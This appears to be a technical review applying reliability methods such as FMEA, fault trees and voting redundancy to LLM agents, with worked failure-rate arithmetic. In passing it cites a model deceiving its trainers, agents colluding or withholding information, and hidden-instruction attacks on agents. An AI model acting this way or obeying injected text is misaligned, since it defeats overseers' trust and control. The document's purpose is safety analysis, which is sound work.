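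| Touzet and colleagues | One method of training models | One example | Severity, occurrence and detection, in words | The authors' judgement |
| Boston and colleagues | An audit agent working on invented documents | Findings from automatic monitors | Severity, on four levels | Levels suggested for each monitor in advance |

Syed and colleagues call their ratings "author-assigned illustrative assessments" and state that nobody has validated them as risk scores. They considered how far the harm could spread, whether it could be undone, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure in time. An FMEA would score detection separately. They graded five failure modes critical and seven high, so nearly half of all pairs of failure modes have the same grade. The grades assume a typical high-stakes setting, and the same failure could matter much less in an agent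 that books meetings.

The scores in *Recursive Governance* fit the formula 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T, where I and A are ratings given to the agent and T depends on the tools it can use. For the agent that executes trades, this gives 0.6 × 10 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2. The formula has no term for how often an agent fails, so two trading agents with the same ratings and tools would get the same score even if one failed every day and the other once a year.

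Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to deceive the people who train it. They describe the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero and the chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that the criticality is extreme. Scores of 10 for severity, 10 for detectability and 2 for occurrence would multiply to 200, well below the 360 for the skipped quality check in radiotherapy.

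### A triage system for an audit agent

Boston and colleagues come closest to using a failure table on a working agent, although they did not test it in a real deployment. Their agent checks whether a company has left unpaid bills out of its accounts. They generated ten documents for each of 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second version of the documents with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of order. The agent ran on all 220 sets of documents while automatic monitors checked for signs of trouble.

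Following FMEA, the triage system sorts failures into types, grades their consequences and deals with the worst first. Its severity levels come from a US military safety standard. Catastrophic failures stop the process, critical ones go to a human, marginal ones are sampled periodically, and negligible ones are handled or deferred automatically. The system replaces FMEA's detectability with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. In the experiment, however, severity alone decided what happened to each finding, because a single simulated system could not supply realistic figures for probability and exposure.

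The monitors raised 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to human investigators. Of those 243, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden macOS files as documents and so set the expected number of documents per run at 20 instead of ten. Boston and colleagues disclose the fault and give the result without those 220 findings. The other 23 came from one monitor, which the team had marked as critical in advance.

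The agent treated every document as an invoice, and this one defect caused 96% of the findings. The monitor that detected it had a suggested severity of marginal, meaning degraded but usable results. But the team defines a failure as critical if it misses significant findings, and the agent reported none of the 100 planted errors. A second defect contributed to the misses, because the step that compares documents never received the other documents. Boston and colleagues conclude that the first problem monitoring finds is the most important one to fix, yet their rules sent the invoice defect to a queue that no human reviews.

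The experiment also shows why a count of findings can't go straight into the occurrence column. The invoice defect produced 10,057 findings, or about 46 per run, but it is one defect that occurred in all 220 runs. The monitor behind the 23 critical findings flags a run when the data from its documents is more than two standard deviations less complete than in the other runs, so its count would not rise if every run worsened by the same amount.

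### Shares of failures and rates per demand

The most obvious source of occurrence figures is MAST, a list of the ways in which teams of agents fail. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, each the full log of one run, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. Six experts read 150 traces and found 14 failure modes, and three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection.

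| Category | Failure mode | Share of failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% |
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
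| Misalignment between agents | Drifts off the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| Checking the result | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
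| Checking the result | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The percentages for the failure modes add up to 100%, so each is that mode's share of all the failure labels. Cemri and colleagues describe them as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces, so a reader could easily think that agents repeat steps in 15.7% of runs.

An invented example shows the difference. A company gives its agent 1,000 demands a month, and each demand can fail in one of two ways. At the end of January, the company fixes a bug that made the agent repeat steps.

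| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures from repeated steps | 70 | 10 |
| Failures from skipped checks | 30 | 30 |
| Skipped checks as a share of failures | 30% | 75% |
| Skipped checks per demand | 3% | 3% |

The agent skips checks exactly as often in February as in January, but skipped checks rise from 30% to 75% of its failures because other failures become less frequent. Another agent could have 700 failures from repeated steps and 300 from skipped checks. Skipped checks would then make up 30% of its failures, the same share as the first agent's in January, but their rate per demand would be ten times as high. A fault tree or an occurrence score needs this rate rather than the share.

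If a mode counts at most once per run, the two figures are related by

rate per run = share of labels × average number of labels per run.

Agents in the MAST collection repeat steps in 15.7% of runs if runs average one label each, and in 47% if runs average three. Cemri and colleagues released the labelled traces, so an engineer can calculate the rate for each framework directly.

Those rates would still describe benchmark tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. More than a third of the traces come from one framework, AG2, working on maths problems and multiple-choice questions, while three other frameworks contribute 30 traces each. The frameworks failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be compared. This mix of tasks, models and frameworks doesn't match the operational profile of any particular company.

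On traces that humans had also labelled, o1, the model that applied the labels, found 77% of the failure modes the humans found, and 83% of its labels were correct. Given its overall accuracy of 94%, these figures imply that it reports a mode in about 3% of the cases where the mode is absent. If a mode occurred in 1% of runs, and o1 was equally reliable on every mode, it would report the mode in 3.6% of runs, and about four in five of those reports would be false. The rarest entries in the table are therefore the least reliable.

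A failure mode can also occur in a run that succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to a different set of agents and separates failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, a run with repeated steps has a 55% chance of failing, only slightly above average, and a run with an incorrect check has an 83% chance. An engineer who put both modes under an OR gate as causes of task failure would greatly overstate the effect of repetition.

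Public bug reports are another source of failure counts. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) samples 385 faults from 13,602 reports and fixes on GitHub, sorts them into 34 types, and traces 28% of them to data in a format that the receiving software did not expect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 1,196 failures from GitHub by the stage of work at which they happened and the ability the agent lacked. Both studies are good sources of rows for a failure table, but neither can supply a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the software ran without a report. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports to identify causes but not to calculate rates.

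Collections of failed runs have the same gap, but they show how much data it takes to find rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and 26 detailed types of failure. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only 81% of the detailed types, and reaching 99% took 2,000 runs. A team that builds its table from a few dozen logs will probably miss failures such as an agent misreading a tool's output.

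Some published failure rates are measured per attack, but an engineer needs the rate per demand. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. If one demand in 1,000 contains such an attack, the rate of successful attacks per demand is about 0.025%, and if one in ten does, it is about 2.5%.

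### Failures that arise between agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report, published by Australia's Gradient Institute, covers agents that work together inside one organisation. It describes six kinds of failure:

- One agent's errors spread to others, which reinforce them.
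- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or talk in circles.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, but the combined result is bad.

Some of these failures need at least two agents because they involve agents agreeing with each other. Others begin inside one agent. Reid and colleagues also make this distinction, and say that interaction can worsen existing weaknesses. For instance, agents that share a model already have the same weakness, and the new problem is that they fail together, a common-cause failure. The report leaves out severity because it depends on where an organisation uses the agents.

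A table with one row per agent, like the one in *Recursive Governance*, has no natural place for failures in which no single part seems to be at fault. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An analyst who asked only whether the search worked, whether the model reported the text accurately and whether the technician followed the instructions could answer yes to all three questions.

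The usual reply is that a row of an FMEA can describe a process step instead of a component. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) defines a failure mode as any way a component or process step can fail to do its job, and its procedure traces the effects through the wider system. The hospital and radiotherapy tables already follow a process step by step. For the maintenance assistant, the missing row would be "the search passes on a procedure without its date". The cause might be a message format with no field for the date, and the control would be to add one. Pan and colleagues include a general row of this kind for information lost between agents and list structured messages among the controls.

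This reply works well for handoffs. The table gets longer, but of the 136 possible pairs among 17 agents, only those that exchange information need rows. The reply works less well for group behaviour. Pan and colleagues put conformity, deference to authority, deadlock and patterns resembling collusion in a single row, and one occurrence score could hardly describe all four. Failures that matter only when they coincide are also hard to represent, because an FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. If agents share a model, an analyst can add a row for that model misreading a certain kind of input and list the failure of every agent that uses it as the effect. In a fault tree, the same cause would be one basic event that appears in several places.

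A row for a handoff also needs a rate in the right unit, since the rate per handoff can be much lower than the rate per demand. If information is lost in 1% of handoffs and a demand involves 20 independent handoffs, information is lost in about 18% of demands.

Researchers can measure such rates. *EAIR* (2026) reports failures between agents in simulated workplaces. It tests ten implementations built on leading models in each workplace and gives the number of episodes behind every figure. In one workplace, the agents disclosed information in 70 of 90 episodes, or 77.8%. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 85%. Each simulation centres on a particular risk, so 77.8% is the rate in situations prone to the failure, and an engineer would still have to estimate how often those situations arise.

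The *EAIR* results also show why a failure table needs separate rows for skipped checks and mistaken checks, as in MAST. A reviewing agent may look at the evidence and still blame the wrong cause for an incident, so skipped checks can be less common than wrong conclusions. Forcing the agent to run the check would reduce skipped checks but might not reduce mistaken ones.

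## A redundant pipeline for reading chemical hazard records

The failure tables for agents contain few measured failure rates, and nobody used them to calculate how often a whole system would fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, made that calculation for a pipeline that reads chemical hazard records. They gave the same web pages to three language models, took the majority answer, and calculated whether it was more reliable than the best model alone. Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy and have long used it for sensors and control computers.

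### The task and the test

The pipeline takes a substance, written as a line of text that encodes its molecular structure, and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists for it. Each statement has a code, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid and vapour. One agent finds the substance's page on the ECHA website, another turns the page into images, and a "safety agent" reads the images and reports the codes.

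The team tested only the safety agent, on copies of the pages saved on 17 August 2026. The results therefore leave out cases in which the pipeline opens the wrong page or cuts off part of it.

The team tested three models as the safety agent: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that a company can run on its own computers. All three date from 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. The team excluded three Gemini calls that still returned server errors after three attempts.

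An answer passes only if its set of codes exactly matches ECHA's own record, so one missing code is a failure even if all three models leave it out. The page shows the EU's harmonised classification for six of the substances, and what industry has reported for aspirin, paracetamol and the antipsychotic clozapine. A match means that the model read the page correctly, but the listed hazards could still be wrong. The classifications are also public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. The prompt told them not to use their knowledge of chemistry, but nobody can enforce that.

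Each demand covers one substance. The team grouped the substances by whether they had a single hazard statement (two substances) or more than one (seven), and declared an operational profile in which 20% of demands come from the first group and 80% from the second. A company could not sort its own requests this way, because it would need to know beforehand whether a substance had more than one hazard statement. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible in advance, such as the size of the molecule.

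### Turning test results into ranges

The calculation has an agent layer, a system layer and a profile layer. The agent layer uses HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability), a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, to turn each model's test results into a range for its probability of failure on demand. The calculation uses counted failures, while other researchers have based similar calculations on the confidence that language models report in their own answers.

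An analyst who estimates a failure rate this way starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seem plausible before any testing. A common choice is a Beta distribution with two settings, α and β. If a model then fails *f* of *n* demands, the mean of the updated distribution is

(α + f) / (α + β + n).

The prior matters most when *n* is small, and analysts can disagree about it. With imprecise probability, they run the calculation with a set of priors and report the lowest and highest results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads three times in ten. With the prior parameters α and β both set to 2, the estimated probability of heads is 5/14, or 36%. If each parameter can take any value from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. Their table gives 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for those priors.

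HIP-LLM is hierarchical because results from one kind of task also affect the estimates for related kinds. Each model has an average reliability, μ, and a strength, ν, which acts like a number of extra test results that match the average. For fixed values of both, the estimated failure probability in one group is

(f + (1 − μ) × ν) / (n + ν).

With no failures in 20 runs and μ = 0.5, this gives 4.5% if ν is 2 and 0.1% if ν is 0.04. Since nobody knows μ or ν, the analyst gives each a distribution, updates them with the results from all the groups, and repeats the whole calculation with other settings. Tunctürk and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings:

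| Model | Failed runs, one statement | Failed runs, two or more | Estimated failure probability, one statement | Estimated failure probability, two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.11% to 7.64% | 0.03% to 2.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.23% to 11.50% | 10.21% to 12.91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.16% to 13.70% | 42.34% to 43.69% |

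No model failed on any substance with only one statement, yet the upper limit is 7.64% for GPT-5-mini and 13.70% for Qwen. Qwen's limit is higher because its failures in the other group lower its average reliability.

The ranges show how much the estimate depends on the prior, but they don't include sampling error. Qwen's range for the multi-statement group is only 1.35 percentage points wide, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval for 30 failures in 70 independent runs goes from about 32% to 55%.

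HIP-LLM does not necessarily give more accurate estimates than simpler methods either. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a true reliability of 58.6%. With a few hundred results per group and the correct profile, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, just below the true value. A simple model with a flat prior gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM's wider 90% interval, 54.5% to 61.0%, contained the true value. Its main benefit is that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the prior.

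### Building the failure expression

The system layer follows HiP-HOPS, or Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, a method that Yiannis Papadopoulos, who co-wrote the hazard study, helped to develop. Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, in *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, explain that drawing fault trees by hand is slow and error-prone, so engineers often do it only once or twice in a system's life. HiP-HOPS builds the tree automatically from descriptions of the parts. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, describe how it works:

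1. An engineer draws the components and their connections. For each component, the engineer writes a local failure expression, which states how the output can go wrong and which internal faults or bad inputs would cause that.
2. Software starts at the system's output and works backwards along the connections. Where one component's bad input matches another's bad output, the software joins the two expressions, until it has a fault tree for the whole system.
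3. The software reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets and calculates the probabilities.

Jahanian and colleagues use the example of a boiler that shuts down if two of its three water-level sensors show a dangerously low level. The control program first corrects all three readings using the measured drum pressure. Any given pair of level sensors has about a 0.00002% probability of both reading too high without anyone noticing. The main pressure sensor has about a 0.044% probability of reading too high unnoticed, which is over 2,000 times as likely, and its error makes all three level readings wrong.

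The hazard pipeline has a similar weak point, since all three models read the same images. If an earlier agent captures the wrong page, the models can agree on a wrong answer, which will then pass the vote.

HiP-HOPS normally takes its probabilities from component data sheets. Language models have no such data sheets, so Tunctürk and colleagues supplied the ranges from the agent layer instead. They wrote the failure expression for the vote by hand and evaluated it as a Bayesian network. For future work, they propose using an existing tool that generates such expressions from an agent workflow.

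### The arithmetic of the vote

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that the three models fail on a demand, and suppose that they fail independently. Exactly two of them fail with probability

ab(1 − c) + ac(1 − b) + bc(1 − a),

and all three fail with probability *abc*. Adding these together gives the probability that a majority fails:

F = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability *v*, the whole system fails with probability

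v + (1 − v) × F.

This formula counts any two failed models as a failed vote, which is slightly pessimistic because the pipeline votes on each hazard code separately. If one model omits one code and another omits a different one, each code still gets two votes and the final answer is right.

At the low end of the ranges for multi-statement substances, the three models fail with probabilities of 0.0003, 0.1021 and 0.4234. The two weaker models fail together with probability 0.1021 × 0.4234 = 0.0432. The other combinations add very little, so F = 0.0434. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that the voter fails once in 1,000 demands, which gives

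0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0434 = 0.0443.

The same calculation for single-statement substances gives 0.0010, nearly all of it from the voter. The profile layer then weights the two groups:

0.2 × 0.00101 + 0.8 × 0.04432 = 0.0357.

The same calculation with the high ends of the ranges gives 0.0620, so the voted system should fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of demands. GPT-5-mini alone should fail on 0.05% to 3.6%, Gemini on 8.2% to 12.6%, and Qwen on 33.9% to 37.7%. The chance of ten substances in a row without an error is 53% to 70% with the vote and 69% to 99.5% with GPT-5-mini alone.

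Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that the vote "did not clearly exceed the best" model. Their figures point further than that, because the two ranges barely touch and the vote has the worse one. When the two weaker models are both right or both wrong, they outvote GPT-5-mini or agree with it, so its answer makes no difference. When only one of them is right, GPT-5-mini has the deciding vote. Adding the weaker models therefore helps only if GPT-5-mini fails more often than the other two do in the cases where they are both right or both wrong. That rate is

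bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c)) = 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.5177) = 7.7%.

GPT-5-mini's estimated failure probability on these substances is at most 2.6%, so it does better alone than in the vote. The vote's reliability also depends a good deal on which models are in it. If we replace Qwen with a second model as good as Gemini and still assume independence, the vote's failure probability on multi-statement substances falls from 4.4% to about 1.1%.

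Voting is easier to justify when a team does not know which model is best. A model picked at random from these three would fail on 14% to 18% of demands, far more than the vote would. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing a redundant system with the best single agent, since a team that decides against redundancy still has to choose one. This is sensible, but it requires enough test data to identify the best agent.

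The weights of the profile layer are also assumptions. The method can derive them from a usage log. If *m* of *M* logged demands belong to a group, the group's share lies between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where *s* is a fixed weight for prior uncertainty. With 10 of 50 demands and *s* = 2, the range is 19% to 23%. The team had no log, so it tried shares from 5% to 35% for the single-statement group, which widened the vote's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

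A profile can matter much more for a model with uneven skills. In the benchmarks that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used, GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short texts correctly and 55% of questions from a school reading test. It would get 87% right overall if the school questions made up 10% of its work, and 59% if they made up 90%.

### A voter that fails

Adding more models cannot bring the system's failure probability below *v*, the probability that the voter itself fails. Tunctürk and colleagues did not measure *v*, so they tried several values:

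| Voter's failure probability | Voted system's failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% to 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| 1% | 4.4% to 7.1% |
| 5% | 8.3% to 10.8% |
| 10% | 13.1% to 15.5% |

If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the pipeline does slightly worse than Gemini's 8.2% at the low end of the range but still better than Gemini's 12.6% at the high end. The pipeline and Gemini break even when the voter fails on about 4.9% of demands at the low end and 6.9% at the high end.

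A short program that counts codes should fail much less than 5% of the time. But some teams ask another language model to merge the answers, and that rate is more plausible for a model.

### Shared causes

The figures so far assume that the models fail independently. The models received the same prompt and images, and their training data probably overlaps, so Tunctürk and colleagues added a beta factor. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version for software in nuclear plants. In that version, all the components have the same failure probability *Q*, of which β × Q is shared and (1 − β) × Q is independent. The three language models do not fit the assumption of equal probability, since one fails on 0.03% of multi-statement substances and another on 42%.

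Tunctürk and colleagues adapted it by basing the shared part on the strongest model. If *γ* is the fraction of that model's failures that come from a shared cause, then

shared part = γ × (failure probability of the strongest model).

Each model's independent part is its own failure probability minus the shared part, divided by one minus the shared part. With a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 only widens the vote's range from 3.6%–6.2% to 3.6%–7.2%.

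This result follows largely from the definition, so it is less reassuring than it looks. At the low end, GPT-5-mini fails on 0.03% of multi-statement substances, so a shared cause tied to it can account for at most 0.03%. The main risk is that the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, fail together, and *γ* hardly affects that. The low-end estimate would rise from 3.6% to 8.3% if Gemini failed only on demands where Qwen also failed, and would fall to 0.1% if the two never failed on the same demand.

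The version Shorthill and colleagues use would handle this better because it allows one component to belong to several groups. An analyst could put Gemini and Qwen in a group of their own. If a quarter of Gemini's failures on multi-statement substances came from a cause it shared with Qwen, the low-end estimate would be 4.6%.

The analyst would still need to find that fraction. Shorthill and colleagues had too little data on software failures to calculate it, so they scored each system against a checklist of defences. The hardware checklist gives a beta factor of at most 0.3, but they raised the limit to 0.999 for software because redundant computers often run identical programs. For language models, Tunctürk and colleagues propose estimating the fraction from how often the models disagree on new demands. Researchers have also used far larger sets of tasks than this one to test whether models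 make the same mistakes.

### Prediction and measurement

The team also took the votes from the same runs, so they could compare the predicted failure rate with an observed one. The voted system gave a wrong answer in one of 90 runs. Fitting the HIP-LLM model to these outcomes gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%, which overlaps the predicted 3.6% to 6.2%. Tunctürk and colleagues call this a consistency check, because both ranges come from the same calls and neither predicts results on new substances.

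Nearly all of the predicted failure probability comes from Gemini and Qwen failing on the same demand. Gemini failed 7 times on multi-statement substances and Qwen failed on 30 of its 70 runs. If their failures were independent, about 7 × 30/70 = 3 runs should have contained both, but none did. If the runs were also independent of each other, the chance of no overlap would be only about 2%, which would suggest that the two models complement each other, though the details are less encouraging.

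However, Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances in this group, and Qwen failed on three others. The chance that Gemini's one substance would fall outside Qwen's three is 4/7, or 57%, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models fail together.

The one failure in the voted results had a cause that was not in the network. A Gemini call on acetone returned a server error, and the system's fallback rule then required both remaining models to report a code for it to count. Qwen omitted a code, so the final answer did too. In the other nine acetone runs, GPT-5-mini and Gemini outvoted Qwen.

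We can add the fallback for when Gemini is unavailable to the formula. The system then fails if either of the other two fails, which happens about 42% of the time on multi-statement substances. Gemini lost 3 of its 90 calls, or 3.3%. If that rate continued, the low-end estimate for the system would rise from 3.6% to 4.6%. Three lost calls are too few for a reliable rate, but rare server errors could add about as much to the system's failure rate as a voter that fails on 1% of demands.

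Sending cases to a human reviewer when the models disagree would avoid this problem. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. In their data, exactly one model failed in 37 of 70 multi-statement runs, so a reviewer would check about 42% of all demands under the declared profile. If the reviewer got 5% of those wrong, reviewer errors alone would make about 2% of all answers wrong. Most of the disagreements come from Qwen, so dropping it and comparing only GPT-5-mini with Gemini would cut the reviewer's work to about 8% of demands.

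### Ten readings of one page

The agent layer counts each run as a separate demand, but HIP-LLM assumes that demands come independently from the operational profile, and ten readings of the acetone page do not. Qwen failed on all ten readings of three substances and on no readings of the others, so the nine repeat readings of each page added no information.

This changes what a perfect score means. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. If these were 90 independent demands, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 3.3%, since

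1 − 0.05^(1/90) = 0.033.

If each of the nine substances counts as one independent demand, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.283, or 28%. Even that figure assumes that the substances are a random sample of what users will ask about, but Tunctürk and colleagues chose them ad hoc.

GPT-5-mini's 90 runs count as somewhere between 9 and 90 independent demands, depending on how similar repeated runs are. Dividing 90 by the divisor used for the hospital summaries, 1 + (m − 1) × *ρ*, gives the number once *ρ* is known. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured *ρ* for programming by running 16 models on 99 recent problems, five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. The median *ρ* was 0.744. At that value, with ten runs per substance, the 90 runs would count as about 12 independent demands,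 and the upper limit on GPT-5-mini's failure rate would be about 23%.

Other kinds of task give similar results. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item give as much information as between one and two independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 questions and 6,750 runs per model. Its models, like Gemini and Qwen in the hazard study, ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Treating those runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

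Repeats are still useful for showing whether a failure is consistent. Qwen always failed on its three substances, but Gemini sometimes read its difficult page correctly, so asking Gemini again might help. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate this variation, and recommend using the rest of the budget for new problems.

Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated their analysis with each substance counted once. They counted a model as failing on a substance if it got most of the runs for that substance wrong. By this measure, GPT-5-mini failed on none of the seven multi-statement substances, Gemini on one and Qwen on three.

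| System | Failure probability, every run counted | Failure probability, each substance counted once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, predicted | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Vote, measured | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2%, or 11.6% to 40.1% |

The measured vote has two ranges because one of acetone's runs failed with a server error. The lower range applies if a substance fails only when most of its runs fail, and the higher one applies if a single failed run is enough. Switching from the first rule to the second raises the low end from 0.4% to 11.6%.

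When each substance is counted once, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlap almost completely. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot separate the redundant system from the best agent. On this count, the chance that GPT-5-mini gets ten substances in a row right is between 2% and 96%, which is too wide a range to guide a decision.

Testing more substances, once per model, would have narrowed these ranges with little extra work. With 270 calls, each of the three models could have read the records for 90 substances. ECHA's records supply the correct answers, so each new substance needs only a saved page. If GPT-5-mini had read all 90 correctly, and the substances were a random sample of real requests, the 3.3% limit would have been justified.

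## Confidence scores and execution traces as sources of failure probability

Tunctürk and colleagues could count failures because ECHA's records gave them the correct answers. Most deployed systems have no correct answer to check the current request against, but they produce other evidence as they run. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. An agent also leaves a trace of its steps. Several groups now use these signals to estimate the chance that a workflow will fail. These estimates change from one request to the next, unlike a failure rate from a batch of tests, which is the same for every request in a group. Software can therefore use them to hold back a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it.

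### From token probabilities to confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a ten-token answer gets 82% and a 100-token answer 13%, although the model was equally sure of every token. Length normalisation removes the penalty by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

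score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L,

where L is the number of tokens. Converted back from a logarithm, the score is 0.98 for both answers.

An answer with an average token probability of 0.98 could still be wrong far more than 2% of the time. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers both scores even though both name the same city. It may also give a common misconception a high score.

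Calibration turns a score into a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines a confidence estimate as calibrated if a share p of the answers given with confidence p are right. A team can run its system on questions with known answers, group the answers by score and record how many in each group are right. If answers scoring about 0.98 were right 80% of the time, the system should report 80% for such answers. Using confidence scores therefore also requires known answers, but only for a sample of demands.

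A calibrated estimate can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. If a system is right on 80% of demands and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The system above scores 0.160 if it always reports 80%, and would score 0.183 if it always reported 95%.

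### How an upstream error travels

Consider a system with two stages, in which one stage finds a passage and a language model answers from it. The search finds the wrong passage in 10% of demands. Tests with right and wrong passages give the model's error rates:

| | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 5% | 80% |

A Bayesian network with an arrow from the passage to the answer gives

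0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125,

so 12.5% of answers are wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers (0.08 / 0.125 = 64%) follow a wrong passage, so better search would help more than a better model.

Suppose that nobody tested the model with wrong passages, and the engineer used its confidence instead. The model works only from the text it is given, so it may report 95% whichever passage it gets. Entering 5% in both columns gives a failure probability of 5%, less than half the true figure. Overconfidence in the search stage causes a similar error. If the search reports 98% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, the network gives 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 6.5%, even with the correct table.

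The engineer could calibrate the final answers on complete runs of the system and learn that answers given with 95% confidence are correct 87.5% of the time, but this calibration holds only until conditions change. If the company adds thousands of similar documents and the search starts to fail on 20% of demands, the system's true failure rate rises to 20%, but the calibrated confidence still implies 12.5%. The network gives the right result once the engineer updates the search's failure rate, because the model's two error rates have not changed.

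Calibrating each stage and multiplying the results is not a safe shortcut either. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same toss of a coin. Each step succeeds half the time and reports 50%, so each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance of success is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

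p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed in 81% of runs if ρ is 0, and in 85.5% if ρ is 0.5.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. With both models they tested, later steps tended to succeed when earlier ones had. Multiplying the separate success rates therefore underestimated the agent's reliability at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of questions, they found such a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was weak. Positive dependence makes the product too low, so if the product is far too high, the confidence scores are probably too high as well. The two errors can also cancel, which would make a bad method look accurate on one benchmark.

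The product also treats every failed step as final, but an agent may retry a failed search and complete the task, as many of the runs with repeated steps did in the failure logs described earlier.

### Confidence in an actuarial workflow

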